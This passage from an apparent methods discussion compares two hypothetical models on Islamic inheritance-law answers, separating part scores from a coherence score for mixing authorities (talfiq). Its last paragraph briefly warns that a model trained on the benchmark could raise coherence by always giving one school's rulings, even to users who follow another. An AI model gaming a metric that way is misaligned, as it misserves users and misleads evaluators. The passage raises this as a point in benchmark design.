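| | Part score | Coherence | Complete answers in the joint set |
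|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 60% (60 of 100) | 60% |
| Model B | 85% | 100% (70 of 70) | 70% |

Model A scores higher on the individual parts, and Model B scores higher on whole answers. Reporting the two scores separately shows that A's answers need to stop mixing authorities and B's need to get more points of law right, which a combined score would hide.

Some jurists would object that the coherence score measures something the law doesn't require. Those who permit talfiq without conditions would find no fault in Model A's 40 mixed answers, unless their parts are shares of a single total. Reporting the scores separately partly answers this objection, because anyone who holds that view can ignore the coherence score. Scoring relative to named positions answers it more fully, because Model A's coherence would rise to 100% under the most permissive position.

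But developers tend to train models to improve whatever benchmarks measure. The easiest way to raise a coherence score is to give one school's rulings every time, even to users who follow another. The objection is therefore a good reason not to publish a single coherence score for disputed combinations. It doesn't apply to impossible totals, since no jurist lets heirs receive more than the whole estate.
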